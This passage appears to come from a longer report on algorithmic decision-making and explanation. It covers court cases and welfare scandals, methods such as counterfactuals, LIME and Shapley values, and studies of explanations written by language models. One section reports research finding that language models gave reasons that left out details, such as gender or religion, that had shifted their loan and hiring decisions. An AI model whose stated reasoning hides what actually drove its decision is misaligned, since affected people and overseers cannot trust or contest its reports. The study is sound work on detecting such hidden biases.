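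The formulas alone did little to settle the case. According to Eppink, no official could explain why a new version of them had cut some budgets so severely, and each witness named a colleague who might know. The plaintiffs spent more than $40,000 on three experts, and their legal team worked over 2,000 hours. The most damaging evidence concerned how the department built the tool. It started with 3,512 records but could use only 733, because the rest were full of errors and gaps. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department had never checked how many people the tool left with too little money. Its staff estimated the share at up to 10% or 15%, which the court took to mean hundreds of people in a programme of about 3,600.

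Human reviewers had once caught many of these errors. Until the department abolished the practice, staff could reconsider a budget, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. Nobody in the department seems to have known how the software produced the budgets, so these increases suggest that a reviewer who knows someone's needs and has the power to change a budget can correct it without understanding the software. The 62% is not the tool's error rate, since the budgets staff reconsidered were probably the more doubtful ones.

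The appeals that remained were much weaker. A manager could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, which nobody had defined, and did not have to explain a refusal. A hearing officer could not change a budget. Assessors scored participants' abilities in a booklet, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not use it at a hearing, because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. The Idaho court wrote that "notice and an explanation will mean little" if a disabled person has to appeal alone. It ordered the state to draw up plans for finding everyone a suitable representative, making the booklet available, defining the "health and safety" standard and testing the tool regularly.

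The court had already halted the cuts and restored earlier budgets, without relying on any of this evidence, because the state's notices failed to explain the reductions. The state could not cut people's budgets until it could properly tell them why. This protected people in the meantime without requiring the plaintiffs to prove that any particular budget was wrong.

Replacing the faulty tool has proved much harder. The state agreed to do so in a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022. The department chose a tool whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group on the plaintiffs' side, a judge ruled in 2023 that denying participants access to the manual throughout the process "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with the state.

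In a *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the same court held the department in contempt for delaying the new tool without asking for more time. The court called this a close question and rejected the plaintiffs' charge that officials had gambled on a secret method. A working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had reviewed the tool, and apparently nobody had asked whether the manual was public. After thirteen years on the case, the judge remarked that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise such settlements. In January 2026 the Idaho Legislature's briefing paper *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) said the department had to go "back to square one". The settlement lets participants use their older budgets where those are higher, so the court has contained much of the harm, but nobody has repaired the system that caused it.

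### Scores that nobody could check in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from their students' test results. SAS compared the students' progress with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five groups. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

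The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that SAS kept its method secret even from the school district. The district did not audit the scores, so its managers could not catch a miscalculation. Teachers could not catch one either, and an expert with far more access than they had failed to reproduce the scores. Even a proven mistake might have gone uncorrected. The district told teachers that correcting one score meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

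It is unclear how many teachers this harmed. Their union, which had over 6,100 members, identified twelve whom the district had pushed out of permanent contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any formal dismissal. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers it had proposed to dismiss or not to renew, citing their performance and their students' lack of progress. The court did not find that any particular score was wrong.

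Public school teachers with a legal interest in keeping their jobs are entitled to enough detail about the case against them to show any error in it. In a Texas case, teachers whose scores came from a company's secret method could not get that detail. The court reasoned that the company could keep its trade secrets, but that the school district could not use secret scores to take away people's jobs.

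The teachers won only the right to take their claim about unfair procedure to trial. The judge dismissed their other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the teachers could challenge the secrecy of the calculation but not the choice of measure. A correctly calculated score would have survived even if it was a poor measure of someone's teaching. The district said it had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, while the lawsuit was under way. The two sides settled in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, and the district agreed not to end teachers' contracts over scores that they could not verify.

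### Harm under a rule that people already knew

Secrecy mattered less in Australia's Robodebt, a welfare debt system that Vredenburgh uses as an example. The system averaged people's income over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing. The government would then ask her to repay benefits to which she was entitled. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for an official inquiry, put the illegitimate debts at about A$1.73 billion across about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment, often through private debt collectors.

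Anyone who understood the method could see what was wrong with it. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in 2023, the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. Tribunals rejected income averaging many times during those years, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, and the agency kept using the method on others. Some people never brought a challenge because disability, hardship or distress kept them from answering the letters.

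Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations concern how complaints could have exposed the fault. The Commission wanted the agencies to tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions, the tribunal's successor to publish them, and managers to respond to what front-line staff told them. It also recommended that departments explain their automated systems in plain language and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. Alongside these measures, it recommended a clear route to review and a body with the power to audit.

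Ignorance cannot have been the main reason the scheme lasted, though better communication might have shortened it. The criticism was public, and government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it would need a change in the law. The public did not know about that advice, which would have been far more useful to campaigners than further detail about the calculation. Litigation forced the government to end the scheme. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts on averaged income alone and conceded a test case that a legal aid office had brought in the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging. Scrutiny of individuals took longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), on its investigation of six people the Royal Commission had referred, came out more than six years after the government gave up the method.

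The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a known rule and much secrecy. For years the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters over small errors, such as a missing signature or a contribution not fully paid, and demanded back the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and later counts were higher. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee of inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which faulted parliament for passing a harsh law, ministers and officials for carrying it out, and the administrative courts for upholding demands for full repayment.

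Parents often could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong, and some received files with many pages blacked out. The tax authority also used a model to select applications for checking. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality. A lawyer for some of the families, a few journalists and two members of parliament spent years exposing the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021.

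An explanation of the selection model could have helped parents discover the discrimination. It would not have spared a mother who really had forgotten a signature from repayment, because the rule applied to her regardless of how the authority had selected her. Parents could appeal to the highest administrative court, which had the power to question and overrule the authority, but for years it agreed with the authority and did not abandon its strict reading of the repayment rule until 2019.

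### Why secrecy was easier to fight than a bad rule

The contrast between the American cases and Robodebt suggests that the legal setting mattered more than how much people knew, although disclosure did expose serious faults in Idaho and the Netherlands. In Idaho and Houston, the constitutional guarantee of due process allowed people to challenge decisions because they lacked an adequate explanation. They could win without proving a single error, which secrecy had made almost impossible. Australians who received Robodebt notices could learn the method, so they had to persuade someone with power over the whole scheme that it was unlawful.

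This supports a duty to explain, though not mainly because explanations help people find mistakes. In the American cases, much of the duty's effect came from organisations failing to meet it, which gave the court grounds to block the decision. Without that sanction, Idaho's cuts would have stayed in place. The duty would also have done little for people with Robodebt notices if the agency could have met it by accurately describing a bad rule.

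These corrections also took a great deal of luck and effort. Eppink was a legal aid lawyer who happened to have time for the case, and the Houston teachers had a union. In 2016 the court ordered Idaho to pay about $400,000 of the plaintiffs' legal fees. Sending each of 3,600 people with developmental disabilities an individual explanation would not have replaced any of this, although it might have led more of them to a lawyer sooner.

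The cases show little sign that organisations take more care when they expect to have to explain their decisions. In Idaho, this expectation even seems to have had the opposite effect for a while. A programme manager testified that the department had meant to test its budget tool regularly but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit was under way. An organisation that expects to defend its system in court may prefer not to know how often the system fails. Houston's school district dropped the SAS scores after teachers sued, but told the court that it was considering all its options, including the same product. Other organisations may well have avoided scandal by taking more care, as Amsterdam did when it tested a welfare-fraud model and dropped it. But it is hard to tell how much of this care comes from expecting to explain decisions and how much from fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

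### When people cannot make sense of a decision

Wrong decisions and bad rules can harm people, but Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue in *Hidden Risks* that people can also suffer "hermeneutic harm", even if the system worked as intended. They define this as emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. It is a secondary harm, like the trauma that follows a mugging.

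Rebera and colleagues draw on psychological research into how people come to terms with events. People compare what happened with what they expected, including how they expected others to treat them. If the two clash, they can change their understanding of the event or their expectations. Rebera and colleagues imagine that a company's hiring software rejects a very well qualified man. The staff tell him that the software weighed a huge number of data points and that nobody can say which ones or how. He cannot tell whether there was a good reason, so he can neither accept that his application was weaker than he thought nor conclude that the company was unfair. Rebera and colleagues also cite a real and much graver example, in which relatives of victims of unsolved murders grieved for longer when the justice system limited what they could find out.

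Explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making a system's outputs understandable, could help the rejected applicant by giving him a reason. Rebera and colleagues think it can only partly relieve this kind of harm. One technical difficulty is that the methods give only approximate explanations of opaque models, and an explanation that its recipient can't follow may show her how little sense she can make of the decision. Rebera and colleagues describe a business owner whose bank refuses her a loan and sends her an enormous data file. She then meets the bank's technical staff, who can name many of the model's features but can't tell her how particular parts of her application affected the result.

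The other difficulty would remain even if every explanation were accurate and clear, because people also expect others to treat them in certain ways. In a variation on the loan example, a bank manager goes through the application with the business owner in person, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She may come to terms with the refusal even if she still thinks the criteria are wrong, partly because the manager took her seriously. Rebera and colleagues doubt that software can fully provide this kind of treatment. In their starkest example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because it calculates that stopping would cause a worse crash. The victim may understand exactly why the car hit her and still be unable to accept that anyone could subject her to such a calculation.

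These scenarios show that the harm is possible, but not that it is common. The definition requires prolonged pain, and most people get over a refused loan. Robodebt is a more persuasive example. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted the Commission's finding that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Someone whose debt is cancelled gets her money back but may still not know why her government treated her as a cheat. To understand that, she may need an admission of responsibility more than a description of the algorithm. Rebera and colleagues agree that people sometimes need to know who was responsible, and suggest that victims might also receive therapeutic, legal or financial support.

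Their account is awkward for anyone who wants explanations to expose errors. They write that when someone is making sense of an event, the truth of an explanation is secondary, as long as it is coherent and fits what the person already believes. They recognise that this allows manipulation. A kind manager could give Ana a plausible story about her finances that let her stop worrying about the refusal, while the stranger's debt stayed in her file.

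## What explanation methods say about a decision

A comforting but false explanation of Ana's refusal gives her nothing she can use to challenge the decision. An explanation is evidence about a decision only so far as it is faithful, meaning it matches what the system does. Nobody can check this by reading a complex model, so researchers have built methods that alter the model's inputs and record how the output changes. Three of the best known are counterfactual explanations, LIME and Shapley-value attribution. All three entered machine learning in their current form in 2016 and 2017, and much of the work since then has been about what their results mean.

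The toy lender is a good test case because its rule is known. It scores applicants by 2 × income − 3 × debt + years at address. Ana's recorded income of 30, debt of 6 and 2 years at her address gave her 44 points, 6 short of the 50 she needed.

### The nearest change that would have brought approval

A counterfactual explanation describes an input close to the real one that would have led to the other decision. For Ana, one such input is an income of 33, which would have given her a score of 66 − 18 + 2 = 50. A debt of 4 or a stay of 8 years at her address would also have brought her score to 50, as would a combination of changes, such as an income of 31.5 with a debt of 5.

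Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the idea into a search problem. Given an applicant's data x, a model f and a desired output y′, a computer looks for new data x′ that minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises x′ for missing the desired output, and d measures how far x′ is from the real applicant. The computer repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

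d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies in the data. A change therefore counts as small if people often differ by that much. This distance also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to understand.

Whoever builds the explanation has to choose a distance, and that choice decides which counterfactual Ana receives, even though the lender's rule stays the same. If a thousand of income, a thousand of debt and a year at an address all count equally, the nearest change is to lower her debt by 2. Suppose instead that income typically varies by 6, debt by 1 and years by 4. Dividing each change by its typical variation gives distances of 3/6 = 0.5 for income, 2/1 = 2 for debt and 6/4 = 1.5 for years, so the nearest change is to raise her income by 3. With ordinary straight-line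 distance, the nearest change is a small one to all three, giving an income of about 30.9, a debt of 4.7 and 2.4 years.

A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With an unscaled distance, one counterfactual replaced a student's grade average of 3.7 with −1.6. After they rescaled the inputs, the replacement was 3.5. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the inputs on which the decision depends.

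The omissions matter for Ana, who actually owes 4. Learning that a debt of 4 would have brought approval would lead her to the mistake in her file, while learning that an income of 33 would have done so, though equally true, would not. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here, but each one still assumes that everything else stays the same. Ana would have to wait six years to reach 8 years at her address, and her income and debt would probably change in that time.

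### A simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each of them, and gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original. It then fits a simple model g to the results, choosing the g that minimises

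Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the real model's output for the altered copy z, and z′ is a simplified description of that copy, such as a list of the words in a text. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original case x grows, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any g that uses more than a fixed number of inputs. The function g is usually linear, so the explanation is a short list of inputs with a weight for each.

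If the software varied Ana's three figures and fitted a linear model to the score, it would recover the weights 2, −3 and 1 exactly, because the toy rule is linear. The yes-or-no decision is harder to explain this way. If every copy differs from Ana by less than 1 in each figure, none gains the 6 points needed for approval, so the lender refuses them all and LIME gives every input a weight of zero. With a wider neighbourhood, some copies are approved and the weights are no longer zero. An explanation is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the neighbourhood's width.

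LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program correctly classified 94% of the posts it had not been trained on, so its accuracy alone gave no reason to suspect a problem. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category.

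Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge two ways the method can fail. If a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation, although the software can measure how well its best linear approximation fits. The simplified description may also lack the features needed to explain the decision. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", highlighting patches of the picture cannot explain why.

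*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such approximations to scientific models like Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know its limits, whereas a refused applicant who receives a list of weights doesn't know when they stop being accurate. The weights can mislead because an input's effect may depend on how much it changes and on the other inputs, which a single weight can't capture. The paper borrows an example about identifying a bee by its six legs and four wings. Someone who hears that the creature has three wings will assume it lost one, but two wings suggest a fly. To believe it is a spider, the same person would need to hear both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings.

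### Dividing the score among the inputs

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In an explanation, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods all express an output as a sum of contributions, one from each input, and that only one way of dividing the sum meets certain conditions from game theory. They named the resulting method SHAP.

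Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the contribution of input j as

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. This is equivalent to revealing Ana's figures one at a time, noting how much each one changes the expected score, and averaging those changes over every possible order. The contributions add up to the difference between her score and the expected score when none of her figures are known. Interchangeable inputs get equal contributions, and an input that never changes the expected output gets zero.

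So the result depends on the people with whom the lender compares her. Suppose that average applicants have an income of 35, a debt of 5 and 4 years at their address, which gives a score of 70 − 15 + 4 = 59. The toy rule just adds up its parts, so the order doesn't matter and the contributions are easy to compute:

- income: 2 × (30 − 35) = −10
- debt: −3 × (6 − 5) = −3
- years: 2 − 4 = −2

These contributions add up to −15, the gap between 59 and Ana's 44, and income is the main reason for it. Approved first-time borrowers have an average income of 32, a debt of 3, and 6 years at their address, and they score 61. Compared with them, Ana's contributions are −4 for income, −9 for debt and −4 for years, so debt is the main reason for the gap. Both explanations are correct arithmetic about the same rule, but the first explains why Ana scored lower than applicants in general, and the second why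 she scored lower than a group of people who got a loan.

The explanation also depends on whether the lender explains the score or the decision. To explain the decision, the lender can count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and start from a single applicant with average figures, whom it would approve. Giving this applicant Ana's income lowers the score to 49 and turns approval into refusal. Giving them her debt, her years or both leaves the score at 54 or more, which is still an approval. Income therefore gets the whole change of −1, and debt gets 0. Yet Ana would have got the loan with a debt of 4, so the 0 doesn't mean that her debt made no difference.

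| What the explanation reports | Income | Debt | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that would have been enough by itself | +3 | −2 | +6 |
| Linear weights for the score | 2 per thousand | −3 per thousand | 1 per year |
| Shares of the score, against average applicants | −10 | −3 | −2 |
| Shares of the score, against approved first-time borrowers | −4 | −9 | −4 |
| Shares of the decision, against one average applicant | −1 | 0 | 0 |
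| Shares of the decision, against one typical approved first-time borrower | −1/6 | −2/3 | −1/6 |

These calculations assume that knowing one figure reveals nothing about the others, but inputs in real data are often correlated. Popoola and Sheppard define v(S) as the average output for people who share the known figures. Under this definition, an input that the model never uses can receive a share. For example, the lender might also record rent but ignore it in its rule. If people with low rents tend to have low incomes, learning that Ana pays a low rent lowers her expected score, so part of her low score is attributed to rent. Another method combines Ana's known figures with other people's values for the rest. Rent then receives no share, but the model has to score combinations that may never occur, such as a very low income with a very high rent.

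Exact calculation also takes far more computation as inputs are added, because the number of possible sets rises from 8 with three inputs to more than a billion with thirty. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews the shortcuts that software uses instead. Some sample combinations of inputs, and others exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. An applicant may therefore receive an estimate of a share whose meaning already depends on several choices she doesn't know about.

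### Faithful to what?

An early measure of faithfulness was fidelity, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines as how accurately an interpretable model reproduces a black box's outputs. Fidelity is easy to compute, but two models can agree on every case for different reasons. If postcode and income are correlated strongly enough, a model that uses income can imitate one that uses postcode almost perfectly, and an explanation based on the imitation would name the wrong input.

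*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides faithfulness into three parts: whether an explanation includes only inputs that influenced the output, whether it leaves out only irrelevant ones, and whether it covers the model's full rationale. It rates methods from 1 to 5 on each. LIME gets a 2 on all three, while SHAP gets 5, 5 and 3 if the values are exact. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, gets 5, 3 and 3. The ratings are expert judgments based on the literature, and Sovrano and colleagues say they are meaningful only for comparing the methods with each other. SHAP's top marks call for caution. In Ana's case, exact Shapley values with one average applicant as the reference gave no share to a debt large enough to lose her the loan.

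An explanation can also be unstable. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) cites a 2018 finding that tiny changes to an input can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. Sovrano and colleagues give both LIME and DiCE the lowest rating for stability, because LIME samples its copies at random and DiCE starts its search from random points. Leonelli regards instability as a structural result of replacing a complex model with a simpler one, and thinks an explanation that varies arbitrarily is worse than none. But exact calculation removes the instability caused by random noise, and some of the remaining instability is accurate, because a faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour changes sharply near a case.

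Different methods also disagree about the same prediction, though people often treat them as interchangeable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper argues that much of this disagreement isn't a real conflict, because the methods compute different quantities. Income came first for Ana in one comparison and debt in another, and neither calculation contained an error. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same reference and treat missing inputs alike before concluding that one is unreliable. This advice is sound for researchers, but it doesn't help an applicant who gets one ranking without being told how the lender produced it.

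### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everybody used the same method with the same settings. According to an earlier theorem, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also summarises, no attribution method can simultaneously meet a short list of desirable conditions, including one for faithfulness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) adds a result about retraining, with a computer-checked proof.

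No ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as salary and bonus. A faithful ranking puts one input above another whenever the model relies on it more. A stable ranking stays the same after retraining, and a complete ranking orders every pair of inputs without ties. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on salary, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on bonus. A ranking that is both complete and stable must put the same input first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

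Retraining a model often changes how an explanation ranks correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs swapped places in the ranking in more than a tenth of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, including salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models on them. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used.

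Correlated inputs swap places only if they are also about equally important. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an online lender, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated inputs, none of which swapped places. An applicant's age and the length of their credit history were closely correlated, but age mattered about three times as much. A lender can check whether its own explanations have this weakness by retraining its model a few times.

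The theorem does not show that a particular explanation is false. If the lender's model relied on salary, "mainly your salary" is a true statement about the model that refused the applicant. But it does not establish that salary matters more than bonus for repaying loans, or that the same reason will hold after the next retraining. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the Shapley values of 25 or more models and reporting ties where the inputs are interchangeable. This suits a regulator who wants to know what models of this kind generally rely on, but is less useful to a refused applicant, because most of the models in the average had nothing to do with her refusal. Twenty-five models may also be too few. In one breast cancer dataset, averages over 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time on which of two nearly identical tumour measurements mattered more.

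Explanations also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines 24 datasets and finds that accurate models of different types attribute their predictions to different inputs. It proves that more data or better tuning can't remove this difference if the real relationship contains an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. The paper does not formally derive how the difference depends on the strength of the interaction, and it leaves some of the variation among neural networks unexplained.

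These results show that a statement like "main reason: income" means almost nothing on its own. To interpret it, Ana would need to know which output the lender explained, whom it compared her with, and which version of the model it used. The lender makes these choices and may have its own reasons for preferring one true answer to another.

### True reasons that don't help

Language models increasingly write the explanations that people receive, using ordinary sentences without numbers. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests whether someone who acted on such an explanation would get a different decision. In the experiments, a fixed set of rules makes the decision and a language model only explains it. The check is exact because a computer can apply the rules to any altered application.

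In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to disqualify the family. A language model with access to the rules and the application explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the correct regulation. If the family then brought its assets below the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse the new application because the family still owned the home.

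The explanation correctly named a rule that applied, but it failed because the two reasons were independent, so removing one left the other in place. An explanation can work only if it cites at least one fact from every separate reason for the refusal. Citing a single reason is enough only when that reason shares a fact with each of the others. For example, if two rules both bar applicants because of the same unpaid debt, paying that debt removes both reasons.

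Ana's refusal is different because her lender adds everything into one score. A higher income can make up for her debt, so a large enough change in any one of the three figures would get her the loan. Rules for public benefits are often lists of separate disqualifying conditions, which don't allow such trade-offs.

The study covers seven rule systems. Four control access to software and computing resources, and three are simplified versions of American rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, at least 95% of the refusals with two or more reasons had no single true reason that was enough. The exception was an access system whose reasons shared a fact, as the theory predicts. The study counts every possible combination of facts equally, so these figures do not show how many real applicants are in this position.

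Arunkumar V then collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models, based on 420 refusals. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program tested whether any change to those facts could reverse the decision. For refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations that passed depended heavily on the model:

| Models | Explanations that could lead to approval |
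|---|---|
| Five leading commercial models | 92–99% |
| Four larger open models | 44–97% |
| Eleven smaller open models | 23–70% |

Even good models did worse as the number of independent reasons increased. With four or more, the commercial models averaged 84% at their lower reasoning settings.

The usual quality checks missed explanations that would not help the person refused. Of the explanations that stated at least one reason completely, 37% would have left the person still refused if they had acted on it. When a refusal had several reasons, whether an explanation named a true one predicted whether it would help no better than chance. Language models asked to judge whether the stated reasons were correct gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations. The best of these models did very well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, but a weaker one did not.

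The test is also lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even a change it never suggests. When Arunkumar V had three of the open models write advice on what to change and then applied that advice literally, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

Some of the failures come from the instructions. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Most of the smaller models did better when they could write to the applicant at any length, and they usually improved further when also told to name every rule that caused the refusal. Asking three of them what the person should change made almost no difference. The most reliable approach was to compute the reasons from the rules and give the language model the full list, which raised the average for the same three models to 95%. An agency that applies written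 rules can do this because it already has them.

In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons rested on facts that applicants can't reasonably change, such as citizenship, so no advice would help. The study does not measure whether explanations from language models make this clear. Its other main weakness is that it relies on software to interpret the explanations, although one person's reading of 200 of them led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

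### Reasons that language models leave out

When a language model makes the decision itself, there are no written rules to check its explanation against. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using seven language models that decided about loans, job interviews and university admissions.

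Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model to suggest details that might influence a decision, such as an applicant's gender or the formality of their writing. For each detail, their software produced pairs of applications that differed, as far as possible, only in that detail. They looked for details that shifted decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain. They counted a detail as unstated if the model making the decisions cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

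They found such details in all seven models. In the loan task, five models approved women more often than men with the same finances, by about 2 to 3 percentage points, without giving gender as a reason. Three models favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, and it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For two applications with identical finances, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have found a sensible financial argument.

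The effects are small, so most of these decisions would have been the same without the unstated detail, and the stated reasons may describe many of them accurately. Some of the altered applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although a filter removed 42% of the proposed details for this reason. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, and the software detected 85% of these planted biases.

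A model whose output mentions more factors is not necessarily less biased. Grok 4.1 Fast's output mentioned applicants' likely background far more often than the other models' did, so the software classified fewer of its biases as unstated. In loan cases, its output sometimes included such details along with a statement that they were irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that their filter can misclassify a passing mention as a stated reason and so miss a real effect.

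They could detect these influences only by comparing hundreds or thousands of paired applications. A lender could run the same test on its own system, but a refused applicant has only one application and one explanation. She could not tell from that explanation that a detail it omitted had changed the decision.

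## Explanations chosen by a party with something to lose

A refused loan applicant such as Ana gets whatever explanation the lender decides to send. The lender holds the model, picks the explanation method and its settings, and may have to reverse the decision or pay compensation if the explanation exposes an error. Advice on how to get a loan next year can help both Ana and the lender, but if she wants to show that the refusal was wrong, she has to ask the lender for evidence against itself.

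*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting cooperative if the people involved share a goal and adversarial if their interests conflict. A company that builds a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it has good reason to explain the tool well. Much of the technical research assumes cooperative settings like this one, but lawmakers mostly want explanations for adversarial ones, such as when a lender refuses someone a loan.

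People come to trust an expert whose explanations hold up over time, and the expert has a reason to be truthful because a lie would destroy that trust. Bordt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears if the two sides deal with each other only once, as a lender and a refused applicant often do. By the same logic, a lender has more reason to be truthful with a regulator that inspects it every year.

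### How much room the lender has

A lender could get into trouble for giving a false explanation, but it rarely needs to give one. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single true reason for a complex model's decision, and that many different summaries of the model's behavior are defensible. The lender can influence which summary the applicant receives through its choice of explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the people with whom it compares the applicant.

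In one test on a standard public dataset, a model predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and four methods explained its prediction for the same person. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while a method based on DiCE's counterfactuals ranked capital gains highest. On another standard public dataset, of German credit records with 20 inputs, a single method could produce more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

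The choice of model also affected the explanations. Two models of the German records were about equally accurate, at 76% and 74%, but for a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. A lender can therefore change its explanations by switching models, and the switch looks like ordinary engineering. Bordt and colleagues also trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

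Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Bordt and colleagues agree, and say their point is that the lender chooses what to measure. Their experiments show that the lender has this choice, but not how often lenders abuse it. Their conclusion that these explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial settings goes too far, since Ana can check a stated debt of 6 whichever method the lender used. The criticism is much stronger against weights and rankings, which she cannot check.

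Bordt and colleagues expect that models people can understand directly will be harder to misrepresent, though they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. Such a model only helps if the lender discloses it. The toy rule is about as simple as a model can be, but a lender that keeps it secret can still choose what to tell Ana.

### Which true answer the lender would send

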